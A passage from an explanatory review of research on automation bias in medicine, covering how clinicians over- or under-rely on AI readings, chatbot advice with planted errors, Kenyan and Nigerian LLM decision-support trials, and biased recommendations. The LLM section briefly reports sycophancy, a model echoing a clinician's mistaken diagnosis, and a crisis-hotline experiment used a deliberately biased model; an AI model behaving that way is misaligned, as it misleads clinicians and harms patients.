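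Explanations may help in other ways. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays performed better when a heat map accompanied the AI's score. When a heat map highlights a real lesion, the radiologist only has to confirm it. When the explanation is bad, the radiologist has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant and then discount the prediction. Heat maps can therefore improve average accuracy even if few clinicians recognise the bad ones.

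One might expect patients' outcomes to correct clinicians more effectively than a heat map does. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who reported working as doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

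The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. The doctors nevertheless treated 89% of the "high-sensitivity" patients and only 56% of the others. As a result, about five fewer of the 30 patients with the low label recovered than if they had been treated at the higher rate.

The doctors' choices also produced evidence that seemed to confirm the labels. With those treatment rates, about 65% of patients with the high label and 48% of those with the low label would recover, because more of the first group received the drug. A doctor could discover the mistake only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. A doctor who had treated few patients with the low label had little evidence for that comparison.

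At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers set the correct answer at 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The average rating was 69.5 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of patients with the high label and 37% of those with the low label. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct answer was zero.

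Since the labels had no connection with how patients responded, they must have caused the gap of about 20 points between the ratings. They may not have caused the belief that the drug worked, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The study had no group without AI labels to show how strong that belief would have been. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are also close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported that figure instead of subtracting the recovery rate without treatment.

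The experiments also differed greatly from clinical practice. The doctors had no medical history or test results that could have contradicted the labels, and nobody had told them the classification might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. But the process that made the labels seem confirmed does not depend on these details. If a hospital gives a treatment mainly to patients whom a score predicts will benefit, it will learn little about how well the other patients would have done with it.

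### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

The main problem so far has been clinicians giving wrong readings too much weight, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's readings too little weight. They hired 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. For each possible abnormality, they estimated how likely it was and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

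The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better on average by copying its probabilities. Seeing the AI's probabilities brought theirs about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. The mean gap between their probabilities and the truth was 0.227 without AI or clinical history, and 0.002 larger with AI. Given the margin of error, AI is unlikely to have reduced the gap by more than about 3%. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced it by 4.8%.

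The average included both gains and losses. AI improved the radiologists' assessments when the probability it gave was close to 0% or 100%, and made them worse when the probability was in the middle, which is one argument for withholding uncertain scores. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but worsened the assessments of those who would have been almost certain that an abnormality was absent.

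To explain this, the researchers estimated how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. They worked with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, and took logarithms so that the pieces of evidence could be added together:

log odds with AI = *a* + *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds without AI)

A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and *a* equal to 0. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.29, *d* was 1.10 and *a* was 0.40. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight it would merit if it were entirely new to them, and gave their own evidence slightly too much. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-reliance "automation neglect".

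If the radiologists' only mistake had been giving good evidence too little weight, AI could not have made their decisions worse, because they would still have moved in the right direction, just not far enough. The model also provided evidence that they treated the AI's assessment as independent of what they had already seen, even though both assessments were based on the same X-ray and often on the same features. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that extra information never makes a perfectly rational person's decisions worse on average, but can do so for someone who overlooks this overlap.

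These results come from one AI system. The researchers had no definitive test for most of the abnormalities, so they took the judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the truth. The radiologists in the experiment knew that the cases were old and that no patient depended on their answers, although their assessments were about as accurate as the original hospital reports. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

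### How one group can rely too much and too little

The two mistakes explain how the same radiologists can rely on AI too little in one case and too much in another. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that an X-ray shows pneumonia, or odds of 0.25. The AI reports a high probability of pneumonia, and it reports such probabilities nine times as often for patients who have pneumonia as for patients who don't.

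If the AI has picked up something the radiologist missed entirely, the odds should rise ninefold to 2.25, a probability of 69%. With a weight of 0.29, they rise by a factor of only 9^0.29, or about 1.9. The radiologist ends up at 32%, which is far too low. (For simplicity, this leaves out the constant and sets *d* to 1.)

Now suppose the AI has responded to the same faint shadow that led the radiologist to say 20%. Its output adds very little, and perhaps should raise the odds by a factor of only 1.2, to a probability of 23%. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap treats the output exactly as before and still goes to 32%, which is too high. If patients need follow-up when the probability is above 30%, the AI has caused an unnecessary one.

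Both failures also occur when clinicians can't tell which of a tool's readings to accept. Imagine 100 cases in which a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether a scan is normal. The AI is right in 60 and the radiologist in 40. If the radiologist gives way half the time, regardless of who is right, the results are:

| | Radiologist gives way | Radiologist does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (60 cases) | 30 errors corrected | 30 errors kept |
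| AI wrong (40 cases) | 20 new errors | 20 errors avoided |

The 30 errors the radiologist kept are errors of under-reliance, and the 20 new ones are commission errors. The radiologist gets 50 cases right, compared with 40 when working alone and 60 when always deferring to the AI. Training the radiologist to be more sceptical would reduce the new errors but leave more of the old ones uncorrected. To reduce both, the radiologist would have to get better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

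The mammography results also show both failures. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, readers in all three groups gave a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggested one was right. Very experienced readers did so in 18% of these cases, and they failed to give the correct category in 55% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the chest X-ray experiment, described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a statement from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

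An average rate of agreement with AI can also hide opposite habits among clinicians. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted almost all.

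The share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% initially to 12% by the second year. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to check it less. Follow-up scans offer some evidence that the AI was often right when they disagreed. When radiologists diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI both found no embolism in 54% of later scans done within 30 days. But treatment can dissolve a clot in that time, and patients who have another scan are not typical. To find out whether the radiologists were becoming better judges of the AI or more complacent, researchers would need independent readings of the original scans, including those on which the radiologist and the AI agreed.

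## Diagnostic advice from language models

Those radiologists received an AI finding whether or not they wanted one, whereas a doctor who uses a chatbot decides when to ask and what to type. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), software that learns to produce text from vast amounts of writing. It can select facts, interpret them and propose a plan in a single reply.

Because the doctor supplies the facts, the doctor can also cause the error. Suppose the doctor of the man bleeding into his abdomen suspects sepsis and mentions the low blood pressure and fast heartbeat, but not the falling haemoglobin. The chatbot may answer that sepsis is likely, and the doctor may take this as a second opinion, although it largely repeats the doctor's own. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) describes a possible loop in which a clinician's mistaken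 diagnosis steers the model to a wrong answer, and the confident answer then seems to confirm the diagnosis. An ECG program interprets the trace without being given the doctor's suspected diagnosis, so that suspicion can't influence its result.

Doctors who consult a chatbot only when they are unsure avoid its mistakes in routine cases, but they use it when they are least able to judge its answers.

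### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested voluntary use of LLM advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and recommendations from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

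The researchers offered half of the physicians GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. They meant the errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from, assessing the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

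| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

The scores average all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the group with planted errors did as well as the other group on the three sound cases, it scored about 62% on the flawed ones, 23 points below the other group. Physicians who never opened the recommendations could not be misled by them, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

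The trial had no unaided group, so it is unclear how much of that drop was harm from the wrong advice. If these physicians would have scored 70% on their own, the wrong advice lowered their scores by about eight points in the flawed cases, and the right advice added 15 in the others. If they would have scored 85%, the wrong advice accounts for all 23 points and the right advice added nothing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial that included a group with only conventional resources, found that access to an LLM did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning. That makes a large benefit from the right advice less likely, but the physicians and cases were different.

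Rodman and Zwaan, in a 2026 essay that HealthManagement.org summarises in *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, argue for judging whether a clinician and an AI together reason better than a clinician alone. Qazi's trial cannot answer that. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the errors, although it clearly did not prevent them. (A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard.)

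### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that Qazi's result shows the known effect of wrong information on diagnosis, not something special to machines. A physician who reads "probable pneumonia" in a colleague's referral letter may be just as slow to think of a blood clot.

The objection matters more for explaining and preventing the errors than for judging the harm to patients, which is no smaller if the objection is right. If wrong information misleads doctors regardless of its source, teaching them about the particular weaknesses of chatbots may help less than having them reach their own diagnosis first.

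Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether the source of advice matters. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was accurate in six and inaccurate in two. Human experts produced all of the advice, but half of the physicians were told it came from an AI system and the other half were told it came from an experienced radiologist.

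Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when given inaccurate advice than when given accurate advice, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were not significantly better at resisting it. These results support Zwaan and colleagues, but they do not rule out a moderate effect of the label. For the internal and emergency physicians, the odds of a correct diagnosis could be nearly twice as high under one label as under the other and still be within the margin of error.

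Gaube and colleagues also reported that some physicians were consistently susceptible. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice, and 28% were right both times. But with only two such cases each, this is close to what chance would produce. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would be wrong both times and 25% would be right both times. Among internal and emergency physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. If they all had the same 38% chance of resisting, those figures would be 38% and 14%. A hospital therefore could not use a two-case test like this to identify doctors who need extra supervision.

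A follow-up with similar labels, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), found that physicians rated advice more highly when they thought it came from an AI, the reverse of the radiologists' preference in the earlier study. They were most accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and included a mark on the X-ray. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether an AI label makes wrong advice more persuasive.

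Changing the label on advice also leaves out much of what distinguishes a chatbot from a colleague. A chatbot answers within seconds, at any hour, and can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after first looking at a case themselves, while software can give advice before they have formed a view. Even if doctors find wrong advice equally persuasive from either source, they might make more errors with a chatbot because they read more wrong advice or read it earlier.

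To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to five groups and give them all the same cases. One group would receive no advice. Two would receive the same correct advice, attributed to a colleague in one group and to an AI in the other, and two would receive the same wrong advice, attributed in the same way. Suppose physicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly with no advice and 55% with wrong advice from a colleague. If they also score 55% when the wrong advice is attributed to an AI, the whole 15-point loss is the ordinary effect of wrong information. If they score 45%, attributing the advice to an AI has lowered accuracy by another ten points. Comparing the two groups given correct advice would show whether physicians follow an AI more often than a colleague, whatever the quality of the advice.

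The researchers would also need to record which evidence the physicians looked at, to find out whether the advice had replaced their own search. To test the effect of the chatbot itself, and not just of the label, some physicians would need to question a real chatbot while others questioned a colleague told to make the same mistakes.

### Chat, visual displays and voice

The form of a tool affects what clinicians read in its replies and what they do with them. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, studied 12 clinicians' experience of three forms: text conversation with an LLM, visual displays of an AI's reasoning, and voice tools such as AI scribes. In 90-minute online sessions, the clinicians thought aloud as they worked through two complex written cases, and the researchers interviewed them about the tools.

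In open-ended chat, the clinicians mostly looked up facts or sought confirmation. They gave the chatbot plenty of detail about the case, but then scanned its reply for a single confirming cue and moved on. Clinicians who read this way have little protection when the chatbot repeats their own suspicion, and they can easily miss a warning further down the reply.

The clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers changed the task. Five of them first had to write a note to a specialist, as they would when referring a patient, and then use it to prompt the model, which responded as the specialist. Visual displays made the steps in the AI's reasoning easier to inspect and compare. Voice was the least practical of the three forms because the clinicians found it disrupted their attention. In all three, they disliked answers expressed as probabilities, even though a probability could warn them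 that an answer is uncertain.

Rahdari's study explored how clinicians use these tools, not how accurate clinicians are when using them. More scrutiny might not reduce errors, since the students in Manzey's experiments sometimes looked at contradictory readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The clinicians who wrote specialist notes were also different from the seven who used the chatbot freely.

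### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Clinics can also have a language model give advice automatically, without waiting for the clinician to ask. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that sends the patient's record to GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the history or diagnosis. The clinician then sees green for no concerns, yellow for advice they can choose to open, or red for a warning they have to acknowledge before continuing. Because the tool mostly comments on what the clinician has already written, it leaves less room for automation bias than a tool that offers a diagnosis first.

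*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) among clinicians with AI Consult. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to one fewer visit with such an error for every 18 visits.

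At first, clinicians largely ignored the warnings. AI Consult also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so Korom and colleagues could count the warnings those clinicians would have seen. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached its clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues on unresolved warnings. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40% among the others.

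This campaign reduced under-reliance, but ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also rewards them for obeying wrong warnings. One clinician complained that the tool gave a red warning for prescribing injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinician worried about the ranking might switch that patient to tablets.

A green result could mislead clinicians too. The reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red result for the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. The colours were therefore informative, but a green result did not rule out an error. These figures combine clinicians who saw the colours with those who did not, so they don't show whether seeing green reassured anyone. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups' final error rates in visits where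 the tool's first result for the diagnosis was green.

Penda's staff filed seven safety reports about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three of these cases, the clinician had not acted on a warning that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of those patients was an infant who died, although the warning may not have been visible to the clinician. In three other cases, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. One of those patients was a woman in early pregnancy who received a drug that is unsafe at that stage. These last three cases may have been omission errors, but clinicians without AI make such mistakes too. None of the reports described advice that created a new risk.

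OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewing physicians. The reviewers did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult, but they judged care from the notes alone, and the tool encouraged longer notes. Pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. Similar shares of patients said they did not feel better eight days later (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it).

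*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured patients' outcomes more carefully. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering a serious error such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have a modest benefit but is unlikely to have a large one.

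The researchers also had a panel of Kenyan family physicians review 1,000 red warnings and what clinicians did about them. The panel judged 42 of the warnings to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore did not fully follow at least 763 warnings that the panel considered sound, whereas they could have followed bad advice in at most 42 cases. The sample contained only red warnings, so it excluded cases in which a clinician relied on a green result that should have been red.

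Estimates of how often AI Consult gives bad advice also depend on who is judging. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases from an early version and found no unsafe advice. Agweyu and colleagues, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), had trained physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, which predate the version used in the trials. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards or saw different kinds of cases.

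### Helpful and unhelpful advice in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how clinicians respond to an LLM's mistakes with real patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas examined 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient, decided on the actual treatment and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

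The health workers changed their diagnoses in 41% of cases. Yet the physicians found a missing diagnosis in about 43% of the plans and an incorrect or unnecessary one in about 19%, both before and after the LLM's comments. The health workers reported that the LLM helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and that it had made an error for only 0.5%. (Reporting an error meant extra paperwork, which may have discouraged them.)

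To find out why the plans had not improved, Abaluck and colleagues had another LLM, GPT-5, compare each recommendation with the physician's own plan. On average, the health workers received 3.8 suggested changes per patient. About 2.0 would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 1.3 would have moved it further away, while the effect of the rest was unclear. Dividing the number of changes they made by the number suggested gives the following rates:

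| Type of recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan closer | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the health workers followed unhelpful recommendations almost as often as helpful ones. They rejected most recommendations of either kind, so they relied on the LLM too much in some cases and too little in others, like the radiologist in the earlier example who defers in half of all disagreements.

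The bottom row slightly understates the workers' judgement. More than a third of the helpful recommendations concerned the history and examination, and the workers seldom followed advice of that kind, whether it was good or bad. Excluding that category, they followed 45% of the helpful recommendations and 36% of the unhelpful ones. They judged recommendations about prescriptions and advice to patients noticeably better than those about tests.

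On a simple count, the workers' choices moved each plan a net 0.3 items closer to the physician's. Accepting every recommendation would have moved it about 0.7 items closer, so the workers' filtering added little. This does not make blind acceptance a good policy, because the count gives an unnecessary blood test the same weight as a dangerous drug.

The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard. Physicians make mistakes, and these physicians may have learned things from the patient that the health worker had not. When the researchers instead gave the LLM the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms and examination, its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made more than one per patient that would have moved the health worker's plan further from the physician's. The health workers also knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, so they may have checked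 the advice less carefully than usual.

Senior doctors from a university hospital also reviewed the written plans for 59 patients, selected mainly because the physician had judged the original plan harmful or thought the LLM had changed it a lot. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only four points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM had recommended more care. The senior doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment. The reviewers in Korom's study also judged care from written notes, so physicians who had examined those patients in Nairobi might have found a smaller improvement.

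## Treatment recommendations: automated decision selection

The health workers in Nigeria received comments on diagnoses, tests and prescriptions together, so their results do not show whether wrong advice about treatment misleads clinicians more than a wrong assessment does. Supporters of the lumberjack effect expect that it does, because the 2014 meta-analysis found the steepest loss at the boundary between analysis and decision, but that meta-analysis included no clinicians. A clinical test would have to give some clinicians an assessment and others a recommendation that follows from the same assessment, which very few researchers have done.

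### A flag or an instruction

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) made this comparison online with 438 clinicians from the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each emergency, they randomly varied whether the summary described the man as African-American or white and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

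One group of participants had no AI. The others saw the output of a language model that was either equally likely to suggest the police for all the men or much more likely to suggest the police for African-American and Muslim men. The output appeared either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model suggested medical help, participants in the recommendation groups saw a recommendation for it, and those in the flag groups saw no flag.

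The table gives odds ratios for clinicians only, with 95% confidence intervals. In the two middle columns, a value above 1 means clinicians were more likely to call the police for African-American men than for white men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. In the last column, it means they were more likely to call the police when the model's output favored doing so.

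| Group | African-American men | Muslim men | Effect of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | n/a |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

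If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 1.54 raises that to about 40%, and 2.82 raises it to about 55%. Biased recommendations produced a disparity that was absent when clinicians worked alone, while biased flags produced no detectable disparity. Clinical training gave little protection, since non-experts who saw biased recommendations had similar odds ratios (1.55 and 1.72).

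Because the man's race and religion were assigned at random, any difference in how clinicians treated the groups had to come from those traits or from the model's response to them. The experiment therefore did not need to establish which calls warranted the police.

But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not prove that the groups differ. In a direct comparison of the two biased groups, based on the published intervals, the disparity for African-American men was 1.4 times as large with recommendations as with flags, but the 95% confidence interval (0.8 to 2.4) includes no difference. For Muslim men the ratio was 1.9 (1.1 to 3.3). There is much stronger evidence that clinicians followed the biased recommendations more than the biased flags (ratio 3.2, 1.8 to 6.0).

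Clinicians followed the unbiased flags to some extent, so they were not ignoring flags altogether. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians who saw the biased model's flags may have found the model unreasonable because it pointed to the police too often. But clinicians who saw that model's recommendations had the same reason for doubt and followed them anyway, which supports the idea that a recommendation is harder to set aside than a flag. The unbiased recommendations also seemed to have more influence than the unbiased flags, although that difference could be due to chance. A hospital that replaced recommendations with flags might reduce the harm from bad advice but also lose some of the benefit of good advice.

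### Stage, wording or amount of information

In the four-stage model, the flag automates information analysis and the recommendation automates decision selection. The two displays also differed in other ways, any of which could explain the result.

The flag and the recommendation differed little in stage, because the instructions already linked the police to possible violence, and a clinician who accepted the flag was only a short step from calling them. But the recommendation also included a judgement about how much risk justified the call, which meant weighing the danger to an ambulance crew against the danger that police officers could pose to a distressed man. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical analysis of decision-support software, argues that recommending an action presupposes value judgements of this kind, whereas descriptive output leaves them to the user, although it is not neutral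 either. A clinician who saw the flag could agree that there was a risk and still consider it too small to justify calling the police.

The wordings also differed in strength. "You should" is an instruction, while "risk of violence" could mean a 5% chance or a 90% chance. A statement that the man was very likely to attack someone might have influenced clinicians as much as the recommendation did, and "consider calling the police" might have influenced them less.

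Clinicians in the recommendation groups also received more information. They saw advice on every call, while those in the flag groups saw nothing when the model favoured medical help. The recommendations could therefore explicitly push clinicians towards sending medical help as well as away from it. This difference alone could widen the gap in the last column of the table.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing firm and tentative versions of both the assessment and the recommendation, and by displaying "low risk of violence" instead of leaving the screen blank. If firm assessments influenced clinicians as much as firm recommendations did, the wording would matter more than the stage of automation.

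The task was also unusual for clinicians. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the decision was not strictly medical, though they compare it to deciding whether to restrain a patient or call hospital guards.

### Recommendations for injured children

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied a more typical clinical decision under severe time pressure. They recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems to judge 12 simulated cases of injured children, adapted from real ones. For each child, the participants decided whether to give a blood transfusion and whether neurosurgery was necessary. They listened to a report of about a minute and a half, then had another 30 seconds.

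Participants had no AI in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as the report went on and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation for each of the two decisions after the report ended. Each participant was due to receive 12 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) |
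|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) |

The full display improved decisions compared with no AI, but the study did not establish that adding recommendations to the information helped. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the recommendations, because the risk predictions appeared with them. A surgeon could have used the prediction, which is information analysis, and ignored the recommendation. Neither display significantly changed decision time.

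In 134 of the 408 decisions with the full display, participants moved on to the next case before the recommendations appeared, so the recommendations could not have affected those decisions. Final answers that participants chose during the report, before either display had shown a recommendation, were right 64% of the time with the full display and 55% of the time with information alone. These figures exclude answers that participants later changed, but there were too few of those to explain most of the gap. Something other than the recommendations, perhaps chance, probably contributed to the full display's advantage.

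Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions. They ended with the right answer in 36 of these and the wrong one in 34, and ran out of time in one. In 31 of the 71, they had already chosen the right answer when the recommendation appeared, and they abandoned it only twice. In another 12, they had not yet answered when it appeared, and they followed the wrong advice in six of those.

Correct recommendations also had little influence. Participants had already chosen the wrong answer in 66 decisions when a correct recommendation appeared, and they corrected only 15 of them. Perhaps these experts would have followed more of both the good and the bad advice if they had seen it before deciding.

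Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Several worried about relying too much on recommendations, but few worried about relying too much on the information display, which one surgical resident called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that such a display can mislead by emphasising the wrong finding. If clinicians are more suspicious of recommendations than of summaries, errors in summaries could sometimes do more damage. This experiment could not test that, because the researchers planted errors only in the recommendations.

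### Negotiating over sepsis treatment

Doctors can also accept part of a recommendation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reports this response to advice from a version of the AI Clinician, a model for treating sepsis. The model sorts intensive care patients into 750 states by their measurements. For each state, it uses past records to estimate which combination of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine) gives the best chance of survival.

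Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from real hospital records, the first without AI and the other three with it. For both fluid and vasopressors, they decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain the treatment. They made the same choices as the AI for 42% of patients when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. With so few decisions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

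Their spoken reasoning varied more than these percentages suggest. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and two accepted some part of its advice every time. Three either followed each recommendation completely or rejected it. The other 12 negotiated, taking some parts of the advice and changing or postponing others. One of them agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but planned to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Seniority did not explain the differences, since both clinicians who always accepted something were attending physicians, the most senior group.

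The researchers regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance. It let clinicians use what they knew about a patient, but it also carries a risk that this study could not reveal, because all the patients really had sepsis. Suppose the software recommends norepinephrine for the man who is bleeding into his abdomen. A doctor who halves the dose has used judgement but still accepted the wrong diagnosis behind the recommendation.

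The clinicians had good reasons to resist. Sivaraman and colleagues had chosen moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians usually did for similar patients. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which generally call for fluid before vasopressors. Some of the doses seemed odd, such as 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven wanted more bedside information, such as the results of a leg raise or ultrasound, to judge whether more fluid would help.

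Clinicians are likely to challenge advice that openly contradicts a guideline, whereas a wrong ECG reading often looks just like a right one. The low rate of agreement in this study is therefore weak evidence of how clinicians would respond to a treatment recommendation that was wrong but conventional.

### When nobody knows the right treatment

It is also impossible to know which of the AI's recommendations were wrong, because doctors see what happens after the treatment they give but not what would have happened after another. A patient can die despite the best treatment or recover despite a poor one, and the effect of a dose depends partly on the care that follows. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore used three reference standards: the AI's advice, what the patient's own clinician had done, and what most of the attending physicians in the study chose without AI.

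| Patient | AI's advice | Patient's own clinician | Most attending physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 76 | More vasopressor | More fluid | More fluid |
| Woman, 39 | More fluid and more vasopressor | More fluid | More fluid |
| Man, 74 | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor |
| Woman, 63 | More fluid | More vasopressor | More fluid |

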